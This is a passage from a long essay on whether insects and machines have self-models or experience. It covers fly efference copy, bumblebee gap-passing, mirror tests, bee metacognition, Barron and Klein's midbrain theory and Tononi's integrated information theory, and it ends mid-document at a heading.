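The response that makes a fly turn with a striped drum ought to make deliberate turns very difficult. When a fly turns left of its own accord, its surroundings sweep to the right across its eyes, and the response should turn it back to the right.

In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed a solution, which *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) explains step by step. The fly's brain sends its flight muscles a command to turn left. It also sends a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to the part of the brain that processes vision. There the copy cancels the image motion that a left turn should produce, and the fly responds only to the motion that remains. The speeds in this table are invented. They are in degrees per second, and motion to the right is positive.

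| What happens | Motion on the eyes | Motion predicted from the copy | Left over | What the fly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drum turns right around a still fly | +100 | 0 | +100 | Turns right with the drum |
| The fly turns left | +100 | +100 | 0 | Completes its turn |
| A fly with its head upside down turns left | −100 | +100 | −200 | Turns left even harder |

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted a fly's neck by 180 degrees and, according to American Scientist's *Expanding Consciousness* (2019), glued the head in place upside down. Once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling. A fly that simply switched off its response to image motion during its own turns would not have kept circling.

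A fly with an inverted head might also circle without an efference copy, because each turn would move the image in the direction the fly was already going. Normal flies would then have to overpower their own response to the moving image whenever they wanted to turn. This seems wasteful, but behaviour alone does not rule it out, so researchers had to look for the copy in the brain.

Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, report finding a signal in tethered, flying fruit flies that could cancel the visual effect of the fly's own turns. The first cells they studied help to produce the turning response to a moving scene, and those on the right side of the brain become more active when the scene moves right. The cells reacted to the fly's own turns even when it faced an evenly lit screen, where turning barely changed what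 it saw. In the right-side cells, voltage fell during fast left turns and rose during right ones. A left turn would normally sweep the scene to the right and excite these cells, so a drop in voltage would counter that excitation. The signal also came at the right time to do so.

The team then recorded from nine cells that respond to different directions of motion. *Quantitative Predictions Orchestrate Visual Signaling in Drosophila* reports that the signals cancel the expected response to rotation around one axis but preserve sensitivity to rotation around others. A fly can therefore ignore the effect of its own left turn and still detect that it is rolling to one side.

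A signal that accompanies movement may be an efference copy, or it may come from sense organs that detect the movement. Fukutomi and Carlson use a crayfish's eye to explain how to tell the two apart. If an experimenter moves the eye, the crayfish has sent no command, so any effect on its vision must come from sensation. If the experimenter paralyses the eye muscles, the crayfish can send the command but the eye stays still, so any effect must come from the command. By this standard, the evidence from flies is good but not perfect. Some cells showed similar voltage changes after the fly had stopped flying, which suggests a command. But in cells that respond to small objects, the signal came about 70 milliseconds after the wings moved, late enough to be a sensation of turning.

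It is also unclear whether flies use the same mechanism for every turn. In *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, Fischer and Schnell (2022) found an inhibitory copy in only some of the cells when flies turned away from an approaching object. In *A visual efference copy-based navigation algorithm in Drosophila for complex visual environments*, Canelo, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared flies with several computer models and found that the flies best matched one in which the background has no effect on the size of a turn. In its published assessment, the journal called the support incomplete because the study had no recordings from neurons and the model left out the fast turns that flies make in flight.

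Cameras with image stabilisation also compensate for their own movement. A small gyroscope measures how fast the camera is rotating, and a motor shifts the lens or sensor to keep the picture steady. The result resembles the fly's, but the gyroscope detects rotation that is already happening, and its reading is the same whether the photographer's hand or a passing lorry caused it. Flies also have organs that sense rotation, a pair of tiny clubs behind the wings. The stabilised camera has no efference copy because it generates no commands to turn.

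The tracking camera does give such orders, and an engineer can easily use them to separate the camera's movement from the movement of things in the picture. Suppose that turning the mount by one degree shifts the picture by 50 pixels. If the program orders a turn of two degrees to the right, the scene should move 100 pixels to the left. If a dog in the picture moves 130 pixels to the left, the program can subtract 100 and attribute the remaining 30 to the dog's own running.

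Even fairly simple animals have similar mechanisms. In one sea slug, the neurons that control feeding block the neurons that make the animal pull back from a touch, so it doesn't recoil when its own feeding causes the touch. Lars Chittka and Catherine Wilson, writing in American Scientist, call the ability to predict the results of one's own movements a key ingredient of consciousness. They may be right, since an animal that mistook the effects of turning its head for movement in its surroundings could hardly experience a stable world. But an efference copy represents only a movement, and subtracting the movement's predicted effects from sensory input doesn't require the animal to represent itself.

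### Bumblebees and narrow gaps

Representing one's own body would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by self-awareness. Bumblebees are useful for studying this because workers from the same colony differ greatly in size, so a gap that is easy for one bee is tight for another. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, trained bees to fly through a tunnel between their hive and a feeding area, then occasionally blocked it with a thin wall that had a gap in it. The seven gap widths ranged from 20 to 60 millimetres, and the bees' wingspans from about 18 to 33. The researchers recorded over 400 flights and removed the wall after each one so that the bees would not get used to it.

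A bee that reached the wall flew from side to side in front of the gap, facing it, and then went through. If the gap was narrow, the bee turned its body and flew through sideways. This works because a bee is much shorter from head to tail than from wingtip to wingtip. One bee with a wingspan of 27 millimetres turned sharply to pass through a 25-millimetre gap, while a bee of almost the same size hardly turned for a 50-millimetre gap. All the bees got through, but when the gap was only as wide as the wingspan, a wing hit the edge on about 40 per cent of flights.

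The bees' behaviour depended on the width of the gap relative to their own wingspan. A 32-millimetre gap is 1.6 wingspans wide for a bee that measures 20 millimetres across but only one wingspan wide for a bee that measures 32, so the larger bee would turn further and spend longer inspecting it. Bees of all sizes followed roughly the same curve relating behaviour to the ratio of gap to wingspan. On the curve that Ravi and colleagues fitted, doubling that ratio cut inspection time by about 72 per cent. People similarly turn their shoulders when an opening is less than about one and a half times their shoulder width.

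Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, write that the bees "appear to know their own body size". They also write that larger bees avoided gaps that smaller ones accepted, but in the original experiment all the bees flew through. Ravi and colleagues are more careful, and do not think their result necessarily shows that bees have an internal representation of their bodies or are aware of their own dimensions.

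The mechanism they propose shows why. As a bee flies sideways, it can work out the width of the gap from its own speed and the speed at which the edges move across its eyes. If experience has calibrated its sense of speed in wingspans per second, the width comes out in wingspans too. For example, if a bee flying at 3 wingspans per second takes half a second to get from one edge to the other, the gap is 1.5 wingspans wide. The bee does not need a separate record of its own width. *Information Is Where You Find It* describes a comparable shortcut in people, who can judge a gap's width relative to their own eye height. Someone who puts on a backpack may have to recalibrate.

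Still, a calibration has to be stored, and the evidence for this is better in fruit flies. Tammo Krause and colleagues reported in 2019 that flies raised in the dark misjudged which gaps they could climb across, and that flies learn their size from how the scene moves as they walk. This memory is a self-model in the broad sense because it represents the fly's size and guides its behaviour, though it may represent nothing else about the fly.

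Chittka and colleagues also cite desert ants that dig out trapped nestmates. The rescuers bite hard at a nylon thread tied around the trapped ant but pull only gently on its legs, and when several ants are helping, each has to distinguish its own legs from the others'. This suggests some sense of where one body ends and another begins. But nylon presumably smells and feels different from an ant, and an ant can feel a bite to its own leg, so the rescuers may not need a model of the whole body.

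### Robots that learn their own shape

Engineers supplied the robot camera's body model, which might be a reason not to count it, but robots can also learn their own shape. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot whose program started without a description of how its parts were connected. The robot moved and recorded how its body tilted, and the program generated several body models that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which the models made very different predictions, so the result would help distinguish between them. After several rounds, the robot used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the model's predictions failed, and the program revised the model and found a new way of walking.

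In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson reported that robots could learn such models from short videos of their own movements. The robots used the models to plan their actions and to detect and recover from damage. These models are more detailed than anything the gap experiment shows in a bumblebee. A robot can try out a movement in its model before making it, whereas nobody has shown that a bee imagines flying sideways before doing it. If a detailed body model were the test of a mind, these robots would do better than the bee.

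### Ants, wasps and robots in front of a mirror

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks on their own heads. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before did not. Gallup concluded that the experienced chimpanzees recognised themselves, and his mirror test became the standard way to look for self-recognition in animals.

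Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts reported in 2015 that *Myrmica* ants pass the mirror test. Ants with a blue dot on the front of the head tried to clean it off when they saw themselves in a mirror, but ants with a dot that matched their own colour did not. Chittka and colleagues say the experiment lacked appropriate controls, which makes the result hard to interpret. In any repetition, observers should score the cleaning without knowing which ants have a visible dot. It would also be surprising if many ants recognised themselves by sight, because ants rely heavily on smell.

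Paper wasps seem more promising candidates for self-recognition, since some species recognise each other's faces. Researchers painted marks on the faces of *Polistes metricus* wasps and gave them a mirror. The wasps touched the mirror more often if the mark was visible than if the paint was clear, but they did not direct their grooming at the mark. They may have taken the reflection for an unfamiliar wasp.

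Failing the mirror test is weak evidence against self-recognition, because wild animals rarely meet mirrors and some species hardly use sight to identify one another. Chittka and colleagues suggest that an animal that explores a mirror and then stops treating its reflection as another animal may already have shown a form of self-recognition. This is possible, but the animal may also have lost interest in the reflection, as animals do with harmless things that never do anything new.

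An animal can also pass the test for simpler reasons. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck at dots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find where a light had flashed. The pigeons then used a mirror to find a dot on their own bodies that they could not see directly. They could do this by combining the two skills they had been taught. Gallup's chimpanzees had no such training, so their behaviour is more impressive, but the pigeons show that touching a mark does not by itself require an idea of oneself.

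Grey Walter's robot tortoises reacted to a mirror even though they had no self-model. A tortoise moved towards moderate light and carried a small lamp that was on while it searched and went out when it detected a light. In front of a mirror, it detected the reflection of its own lamp and headed towards it. The lamp then went out, so the reflection disappeared and the tortoise started searching again, which turned the lamp back on. This cycle made the robot flicker and jig about. Walter remarked that if an animal did this, people might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness, but the tortoise needed only a light sensor and a lamp that affected each other.

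More recent robots come much closer to passing the real test. In 2021 Matej Hoffmann and colleagues trained a program to reproduce images of a humanoid robot's face. When they marked the face, the program reproduced it without the mark, and the difference between the two images showed where the mark was. The robot then reached for that spot, using a connection it had already learned between what it saw and the positions of its arm. The program contained a model of the robot's appearance, but the researchers had designed it to treat the face in the mirror as the robot's own. This shows that passing the test involves several separate abilities, and that a robot can have them without forming the thought "that is me".

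### Declining a difficult choice

People often realise that they don't know something and put off a decision. Psychologists call such knowledge about one's own knowledge metacognition. Perry and Barron (2013), in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, tested whether bees have it. Perry describes the experiment in The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*. Free-flying honeybees entered a chamber with a target holding sugar water above a black bar and one holding a bitter liquid below it. The researchers made the choice harder by moving the targets closer to the bar. On some trials a bee could fly on to a second chamber without choosing, and on others it had to choose.

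Bees left more often when the targets were close to the bar. They also made a higher proportion of correct choices when they were free to leave, which suggests that they stayed mainly for trials they could solve. Some bees also used the exit in a new task. But individual bees varied a good deal. In an early version of the experiment, only 10 of 23 bees learned to use the exit and returned for enough trials, and only 4 of those 10 used it in the new task.

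Perry and Barron considered a simpler explanation based on association. The bees might have learned that some displays often lead to a bitter taste and that leaving avoids it. An invented example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose a bee misjudges a target's height by 1 or 3 millimetres, up or down, with all four errors equally likely. On a hard trial the target is 2 millimetres above the bar, so it appears to be either 1 millimetre below the bar or 1, 3 or 5 millimetres above it. A bee that has to choose is right three times out of four. If it can leave, and does so whenever a target looks less than 2 millimetres from the bar, it skips half of the hard trials and is right on the rest. On an easy trial the target is 6 millimetres above the bar and appears to be 3, 5, 7 or 9 millimetres above it, so the bee always stays and chooses correctly.

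This bee leaves more often on hard trials and is more accurate when it can leave. But it responds only to how high the target looks, so it does not need to represent its own uncertainty.

Perry replies that nobody knows which explanation is simpler for a brain. A bee that uses associations still has to distinguish hard trials from easy ones and weight them differently, and computing uncertainty may be just as easy. This is a fair point, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer metacognition over association. Chittka and colleagues recommend tests closer to those that researchers use with mammals. Rats, for example, wait longer for a delayed reward after choices that are more likely to be correct.

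The tracking camera could easily pass Perry and Barron's test. Its recognition program can attach a score to each answer, such as 0.95 for "dog". An engineer could program it to follow anything that scores above 0.8 and otherwise wait for a better view. It would then decline the hard cases and make fewer mistakes. We could call this a simple form of metacognition, but a programmer can produce it in a few lines of code.

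### Does experience require any of this?

Higher-order theories of consciousness connect experience most closely with self-representation. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when someone has a suitable thought that they are in that state. The thought must not seem to them to come from observation or reasoning. A common example is a driver on a familiar road who suddenly realises that he has been steering round bends for miles without noticing. On this theory, he saw the road all along but did not see it consciously, because he had no thought that he was seeing it. Critics answer that he may have experienced the road and then forgotten it.

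Some experimental evidence supports these theories. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by another image that made it hard to see. People identified the shape equally well in two conditions, but in one they more often said they had seen it. In that condition there was also more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, which many higher-order theorists think helps the brain represent its own states. So experience may depend on something beyond processing the stimulus. But the extra activity could also come from deciding what to report, and people may have needed less evidence to say "seen" in that condition.

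If a higher-order thought requires a concept of experience, bees probably have no experience, since neither the gap experiment nor the exit experiment suggests they have such a concept. Carruthers reached a similar conclusion about most animals when he defended a higher-order theory, though he now holds a different theory. Babies are a harder problem, because most children don't start to pass the mirror test until around 18 months and usually can't explain that someone else has a false belief until they are about four. A demanding higher-order theory might therefore imply that a newborn with colic feels nothing, which most people would consider a good reason to reject the theory.

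Rosenthal answers that the necessary thoughts can be very simple and do not require a developed idea of a mind. This makes the theory more plausible for babies, but it also gives us less reason to exclude insects. In Lau's version of the theory, an automatic mechanism distinguishes sensory brain activity that reflects the world from noise. A baby could have such a mechanism without thinking about itself, and an insect might have one too, though nobody has shown that insects do. The fly's efference copy is not such a mechanism, because it predicts image motion and does not assess whether the fly's visual states are reliable.

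Other philosophers deny that experience needs any self-representation. Dretske argued that a conscious experience is one that makes a creature aware of something, whether or not the creature is aware of having the experience. Someone can be aware of a red flower without thinking about their own seeing. People absorbed in music also seem to have vivid experiences without thinking about themselves, although a higher-order theorist could say that they have the relevant thoughts but don't notice them. Barron and Klein argue that insects have experience by comparing parts of the insect brain to the human midbrain, and they don't require self-reflection either.

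It is also unclear why a thought about a mental state would make that state felt, since thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious. Rosenthal would reply that a rock is not a mental state, and that a conscious state is simply a mental state one is aware of being in. But this sounds more like a definition of "conscious" than an explanation of why toothache hurts.

Dretske's view seems more plausible for simple experiences. Pain in particular does not seem to require an idea of oneself as a creature that feels pain. But blindsight is still difficult for him, because he has to explain what the visual states of people with blindsight lack without appealing to self-representation.

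Whichever theory is right, a simple self-model is not sufficient for experience unless cameras can have experience too. Engineers can program a tracking camera to predict how its movements will shift the picture and to score how reliable its answers are, and they can give a robot a detailed model of its own body. A self-model might still be necessary, or might matter in combination with other features. A higher-order theorist can say that the camera's score does not count, because the self-model has to represent a mental state and the camera's recognition of a dog is not one. But then we have to know whether the camera has mental states before we can say whether it has the right kind of self-model.

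## Does its brain build one picture of the animal in its surroundings?

A fly that allows for its own turns and a robot that learns its own shape have each solved one problem. Barron and Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), argued that experience arises when a brain combines many such solutions into one picture of the animal in its surroundings. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

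- In vertebrates, structures in and around the midbrain combine sensation, bodily needs and memory into a simulation of the moving animal in space.
- A simulation of this kind is sufficient for experience.
- Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
- Insects therefore have the capacity for experience.

Barron and Klein do not think experience requires self-reflection. They took their claims about vertebrates from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes the result as an argument from analogy with a specific theory behind it. This is better than just noticing that bees and people have something in common, because the theory specifies which similarities matter. But the argument depends on that theory, so its conclusion about bees can be no more secure than the theory about people.

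### What the midbrain does

The midbrain is part of the brainstem and lies well below the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain. Merker's system also includes nearby structures outside the midbrain, such as the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia. In *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, Klein and Barron (2016) describe how the parts work together.

The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines sight, hearing and touch with information about how the eyes and body are moving. The senses use different coordinates. Suppose a twig snaps 30 degrees to the left of someone's nose while they are looking 20 degrees to the left. The ears locate the sound relative to the head, but the eyes need to move only another 10 degrees to reach it. The colliculus can allow for this difference because it receives signals about eye position.

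The hypothalamus monitors what the body needs, such as food or warmth. In the basal ganglia, possible actions compete for control of the muscles. The outcome depends on where things are, how much the animal needs them and what happened last time, so a thirsty animal may pass a nearby meal on its way to a distant pool. Merker thinks this arrangement suits animals that move about, because correcting for their own movement once for all the senses is more efficient than doing it separately for each.

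Key, Arlinghaus and Browman, in *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, doubt even that the midbrain produces an integrated representation that drives behaviour. But the colliculus clearly combines information from different senses and helps direct the eyes. It is easier to doubt that this amounts to a "simulation", since a map of the targets around an animal is less than a simulation of the animal among them. Key and colleagues' more serious objection is that the midbrain is not sufficient for experience.

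### Experience with little or no cortex

Merker's best-known evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of the cortex before birth, often because of a stroke. He spent a week with five of these children and their families. In 2007 he reported that they were often alert, smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they were not. They also seemed to prefer familiar toys and tunes.

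Smiling and crying might not require experience, though it is hard to watch one of these children laugh and believe that the child feels nothing. Most of the children also keep some cortex. Merker replied that the remaining cortex does not match their abilities. It is often in areas that process vision, yet the children usually hear better than they see. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* disputes his use of this evidence and of experiments on rats without a cortex, and argues that people need a cortex to have experience.

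In the middle of the twentieth century, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed large areas of cortex from patients who were awake under local anaesthetic, and they stayed conscious. Klein and Barron say that no single part of the cortex seems to be essential for consciousness, whereas damage to deeper structures can abolish it. This suggests that the deeper structures are necessary, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient, because they might only keep the cortex running while the cortex produces consciousness. Removing one area of cortex at a time also doesn't show that a person could stay conscious without any of it.

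The evidence from anaesthesia is ambiguous in the same way. In 2012 Jaakko Långsjö and colleagues scanned volunteers as they came round, and saw activity return mainly in deep brain structures and one part of the cortex, the anterior cingulate. A critic objected that this still involves some cortex. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, replied that Långsjö's team thought only minimal cortical activity was necessary at this stage, and that patients with damage to the anterior cingulate on both sides can apparently still be conscious. This is a fair answer about the anterior cingulate, but minimal activity is still some activity, and scans that look for changes can miss areas that were active throughout.

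Blindsight is a harder case for Klein and Barron. In people with blindsight, the superior colliculus still receives signals from the eyes and probably helps them point at things they say they can't see. If the colliculus's model of surrounding objects were enough for experience, these people should see the objects. Klein and Barron answer that the midbrain gives people the capacity to experience anything at all, and the cortex does much to determine what they experience. They take no position on whether structures below the cortex are enough for any particular visual experience.

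This answer is consistent but incomplete. A capacity with no contents is not an experience, so if the cortex supplies the contents in people, we need to know what supplies them in a bee. Klein and Barron reply that an animal that has lost part of its cortex differs from one that never had a cortex. In 1966 the physiologist James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats stopped responding to objects on the opposite side. They began to respond again when he removed the colliculus on the other side of the brain. So some effects of losing cortex come from a disturbed balance among the parts that remain. But Sprague's cats only turned towards objects, and people with blindsight can also respond to objects they report not seeing, so the cats' recovery doesn't show that they experienced what they turned towards.

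Mallatt and Feinberg mostly agree with the case for insects, but they consider parts of Merker's theory the weak point in that case. They suggest that the cortex took over functions that deeper structures performed in earlier vertebrates. If they are right, people could need a cortex for experience while fish and insects do not. However, this would also weaken the evidence for experience in insects, because Barron and Klein's argument relies on evidence from people that midbrain processing is sufficient for experience. People could not provide that evidence if their experience depended on the cortex.

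Key proposes that a nervous system has experience only if it contains networks that observe and represent its sensory processing. Klein and Barron think this comes close to putting a little viewer inside the head. They add that if a statistical summary of sensory signals is enough to count as such a representation, insects have them too.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the simulation is sufficient for experience, which is also the claim with the least support. The evidence from patients concerns the midbrain, which bees don't have, so Barron and Klein need a second step to extend the claim to bees. They have to assume that the midbrain supports experience because of the job it does, and not because of its cells, its rhythms or its connections with the rest of the brain. Brain injuries cannot easily test this assumption, because an injury that stops the midbrain doing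 its job also disrupts those other features.

### A compass in the fly's brain

Barron said in Macquarie University's *Insects could shed light on evolution of consciousness* that the insect brain is "doing the same job" as the midbrain. He and Klein match the two roughly as follows.

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the moving animal among objects | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
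| Signal what the body needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of neurons that adjust the activity of others |
| Learn what things are worth | Basal ganglia and parts of the midbrain | Mushroom bodies |
| Choose one action | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, a large region that leads to the motor system |

Merker himself did not include insects in 2007. He relied on an older description in which the insect's brain mainly collects sensations and the nerve clusters in its body select the actions. Klein and Barron consider this description out of date, because small injuries near the central complex can stop an insect from starting to move. The jewel wasp takes advantage of this by stinging a cockroach in the brain. The cockroach can still walk, but it rarely does until the wasp leads it away by an antenna. Merker has since broadly agreed with Klein and Barron.

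Flies provide the clearest view of the central complex at work. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fruit fly's head still under a microscope and let the fly walk on a floating ball. When the fly tried to turn, a display around it moved as its surroundings would have appeared to. The researchers had altered neurons that form a ring in the central complex so that they glowed when active. Usually only one patch of the ring glowed, and when the fly turned, the patch moved round the ring by a corresponding angle, so a 90-degree turn moved it a quarter of the way round.

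The patch moves consistently as the fly turns, but it does not point north, and its position relative to a landmark differs from fly to fly. In darkness it kept following the fly's turns, although errors built up, and it could stay in place for many seconds while the fly stood still.

The ring works because active neurons excite their neighbours and, through other cells, inhibit neurons further away. Activity therefore gathers in one patch and keeps itself going. When the fly turns one way, another set of neurons becomes more active and excites the section next to the patch, which moves the patch along. A mirror-image set moves it back when the fly turns the other way. Seeing a landmark corrects errors in the patch's position. In 2019 Jonathan Green and colleagues artificially shifted the patch in flies that were walking on a steady course. The flies slowly turned until the patch was back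 where it had been, so the fly itself uses the signal to steer.

This is good evidence that an insect keeps track of its direction, but a direction is a single angle, which is much less than a picture of the animal in its surroundings. Cruse and Schilling asked in 2016 whether insects need an integrated spatial model to navigate. Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner had built an artificial network in 2011 that could travel between feeding sites and take shortcuts as bees and ants do. It stored landmarks separately, with no common map relating them.

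Klein and Barron answer that their argument requires only a lightweight model, which the brain can construct as it goes along and need not store. They point out that several systems work together in insects. What an insect has learned in its mushroom bodies affects whether its central complex steers it towards an object, and smells associated with food may attract it only when it is hungry. That is a reasonable description of insects, but requiring only a lightweight model means that more machines will meet the requirement too.

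### Jellyfish, worms and robot vacuum cleaners

Klein and Barron require more than movement and sensing before they attribute experience to an animal. They exclude box jellyfish, which have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, because each sense organ steers the animal by acting on the nerves and muscles near it, and nothing brings the information together.

Klein and Barron also exclude the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm that does have a centralised nervous system. It combines several senses, learns and remembers. But it cannot detect where objects are in relation to itself, so it can only link things that occur together. A hungry nematode moves about more and wanders at random, whereas a hungry bee flies to where it found food before, even if none is there now. Plants don't qualify either, and as far as Klein and Barron know, neither does any machine built by 2016.

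Edelman, Moyal and Fekete (2016), in *To bee or not to bee?*, support the case for awareness in bees but doubt the case against it in nematodes. They accept that an animal without spatial senses can't have awareness like a vertebrate's, but ask why it should have none at all. They think a sense of being a self at the centre of things is only one possible content of experience, and that Merker's theory explains what it is like to be a vertebrate better than it explains awareness in general. They want a mathematical theory that explains why certain processing should produce experience. Klein and Barron agree that the right description will probably be computational, but want to tie it closely to problems animals had to solve as they evolved.

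Klein and Barron's most recent version, *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), is more computational. They argue that a moving animal has to convert its senses, needs and memories into a common form before it can compare possible actions. For each action, the brain estimates a separate value for each need. They call the system that does this a phenomenal interface, and add that the animal should not simply weight the values and add them up. The invented example below shows why, with each action scored out of 10 for food and for safety.

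| Action | Food | Safety | Total if food counts for 70% | Total if both count equally | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in the open | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Hide | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Feed under a leaf | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An insect that must both eat and avoid being eaten should feed under the leaf. But no choice of weights gives that action the highest total, because one of the other actions always scores at least 5. The insect has to use the values in some other way, such as comparing the lower scores. Klein and Barron think that the nematode's drives mostly run side by side and inhibit one another, so it probably cannot make such comparisons.

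Robot vacuum cleaners seem to do much of what the theory requires. Many build a map of the home, correct it for their own movements, steer round chairs and return to a charger when the battery runs low. But Klein and Barron say these robots probably lack a phenomenal interface. They think a robot would have to solve the problem in a way sufficiently similar to the bee's, by performing a particular operation on its information, which they call π. It is not enough that the same words, such as "self-location", describe both.

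They compare this with early research on chromosomes, which explained much about inheritance before anyone knew how chromosomes carried it. A closer comparison might be a chemist who refers to "whatever in willow bark relieves pain" before knowing what the substance is. Another drug could relieve pain without being that substance. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner could navigate without carrying out π.

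Nobody yet knows what π is. Klein and Barron think that insects carry it out with circuits very different from a mammal's, so they cannot exclude the vacuum cleaner just because its circuits are different. They need a description of π that covers people and bees but not the vacuum cleaner, and they have not given one. A simpler difference is that most robot vacuum cleaners follow a fixed order of priorities, with charging first and cleaning second, whereas a bee has to balance food, energy, danger and the needs of its colony. But an engineer could give a robot more needs and a better way to balance them.

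### Robots that do the same things

Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, thought Klein and Barron's definition of experience was so broad that it could apply to some modern robots. Robots already combine sensor data with information about their own position and battery, and they can search for an object that is out of sight. A bee could hardly forage without some model of its own movement through its surroundings, so the dispute is over whether that model counts as experience.

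In *Reply to Adamo, Key et al., and Schilling and Cruse*, Klein and Barron (2016) denied that they had simply defined experience as a kind of integrated processing. They use "experience" in Nagel's sense and propose the processing as its mechanism. This answers the complaint about definitions, but the problem of robots remains. If the processing is sufficient for experience, a robot that does the same processing has experience, however we define the word.

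Adamo also argued that any extra neurons needed for experience would be a proportionately greater burden on a tiny brain, so natural selection might not favour them. This objection is weaker, because if Klein and Barron are right, experience comes with the system that controls behaviour and requires no extra neurons. They also point out that a bee can do with a few neurons what a mammal needs a large brain region to do. The human nucleus accumbens, which helps to process rewards, is larger than a bee's whole brain.

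A walking machine illustrates Adamo's main point. Cruse and Schilling (2013), in *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?*, describe reaCog, an artificial network that controls a six-legged walker and navigates much as insects do. It can also invent new movements and, like the robots that learn their own shape, test them in a body model first. For example, if the walker is about to lose its balance, it can pause, try moving a different leg in the model, and make the movement only if the simulated body stays up. Cruse and Schilling discuss which properties of consciousness such a network has, but set aside whether it has subjective experience.

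Critics of a different kind say that no comparison of functions could settle the matter. Conscious Entities' *Insect thoughts* (2016) argues that if we can imagine someone with a complete human brain and no felt experience, then a roughly similar structure in an insect proves nothing. Klein and Barron are not persuaded by arguments from what we can imagine, and expect science to show where such arguments go wrong. *Pondering “consciousness”* (2025) objects that Klein and Barron, like several other theorists, assume that the functions they describe are felt. They do, and their 2025 article says so openly. They begin by assuming that activity in certain structures is sufficient for consciousness, and then try to describe that activity.

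### A fly's brain in a computer

Computer models of the fly let us ask what would happen if a machine copied the insect more closely. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain to build a model of more than 125,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its inputs into a total that fades over time, and it fires if the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. The model correctly predicted several results in living flies.

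Also in 2024, Sibo Wang-Chen and colleagues concentrated on the body, describing a simulated fly with jointed legs, eyes and a sense of smell. In one test it followed another simulated fly, using other scientists' model of the visual system, which was based on the wiring of real flies. A separate controller designed by Wang-Chen's team moved its legs.

These models reproduce some of the route from sensation to movement, but not yet the combination that interests Klein and Barron. Shiu's model has no hunger, does not learn, and leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how a real brain responds. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas the living fly's compass stays active in the dark, so copying the wiring is not enough to reproduce what the brain does. A later model might add a working compass, changing needs and learned values, and connect them to a virtual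 body. Klein and Barron say their theory is not limited to biological systems, so they would have to consider whether that model carried out π.

They would have to ask the same question about the robot camera, which already has a body model, if an engineer added a map of its surroundings, several competing needs and memories of what has met those needs before. The bare sensor, the automatic camera and the tracking camera have no needs to combine with what they detect, so the theory gives a principled reason to separate them from the bee, but it does not yet give one for the improved robot. On the 2016 version, a simulation of the moving animal is sufficient for experience, and it is hard to see how Barron and Klein could deny that the robot has the capacity for it. On the 2025 version, they can say that the answer depends on π. This is more cautious, but we cannot check the robot or the bee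 until somebody says what π is.

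## Does it work as a single integrated system?

Klein and Barron cannot yet describe the operation that would separate a bee from a robot. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi offers a much more exact proposal, a formula meant to measure how much experience any physical system has. His integrated information theory identifies experience with the information a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate independently. Tononi introduced the idea using the examples of a light sensor and a camera, so his theory is the most direct attempt to explain what a camera lacks.

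### One photodiode and a million

*An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) describes two thought experiments, which Tononi used again in a fuller statement of the theory in 2008. In the first, a person facing a blank screen says "light" when it is on and "dark" when it is off. A photodiode facing the same screen beeps when the screen is on. Both give the right answer every time, but presumably only the person sees anything.

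Tononi thinks the photodiode and the person differ in how many alternatives each rules out. Information in this sense is a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin has two possible results, so seeing it land gives 1 bit, while seeing the roll of a fair die gives about 2.6. The photodiode also has two states, so its beep rules out one alternative and generates 1 bit. The screen could have shown the person any frame of any film, and each frame would have put the person in a different state. Seeing plain light therefore rules out an enormous number of alternatives, even if the person never thinks about them.

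By this standard alone, a camera would do extremely well. Tononi's second example is an idealised sensor chip with a million photodiodes, each either on or off. It has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, or 1,000,000 bits, yet he thinks nobody would believe that it is conscious. He argues that it lacks integration. The photodiodes do not affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would not change how each one responds to its own patch of light. Disconnecting the parts of a brain, by contrast, is disastrous. Experience also seems integrated, since people can't see the left half of a scene separately from the right half, or a thing's colour separately from its shape.

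In a real charge-coupled device, like the one in Wilkins's camera, the charge from each element passes through other elements on its way out, so cutting the chip up would ruin the picture. But the charge travels in only one direction, and later versions of the theory don't count one-way flow as integration.

### Calculating integrated information

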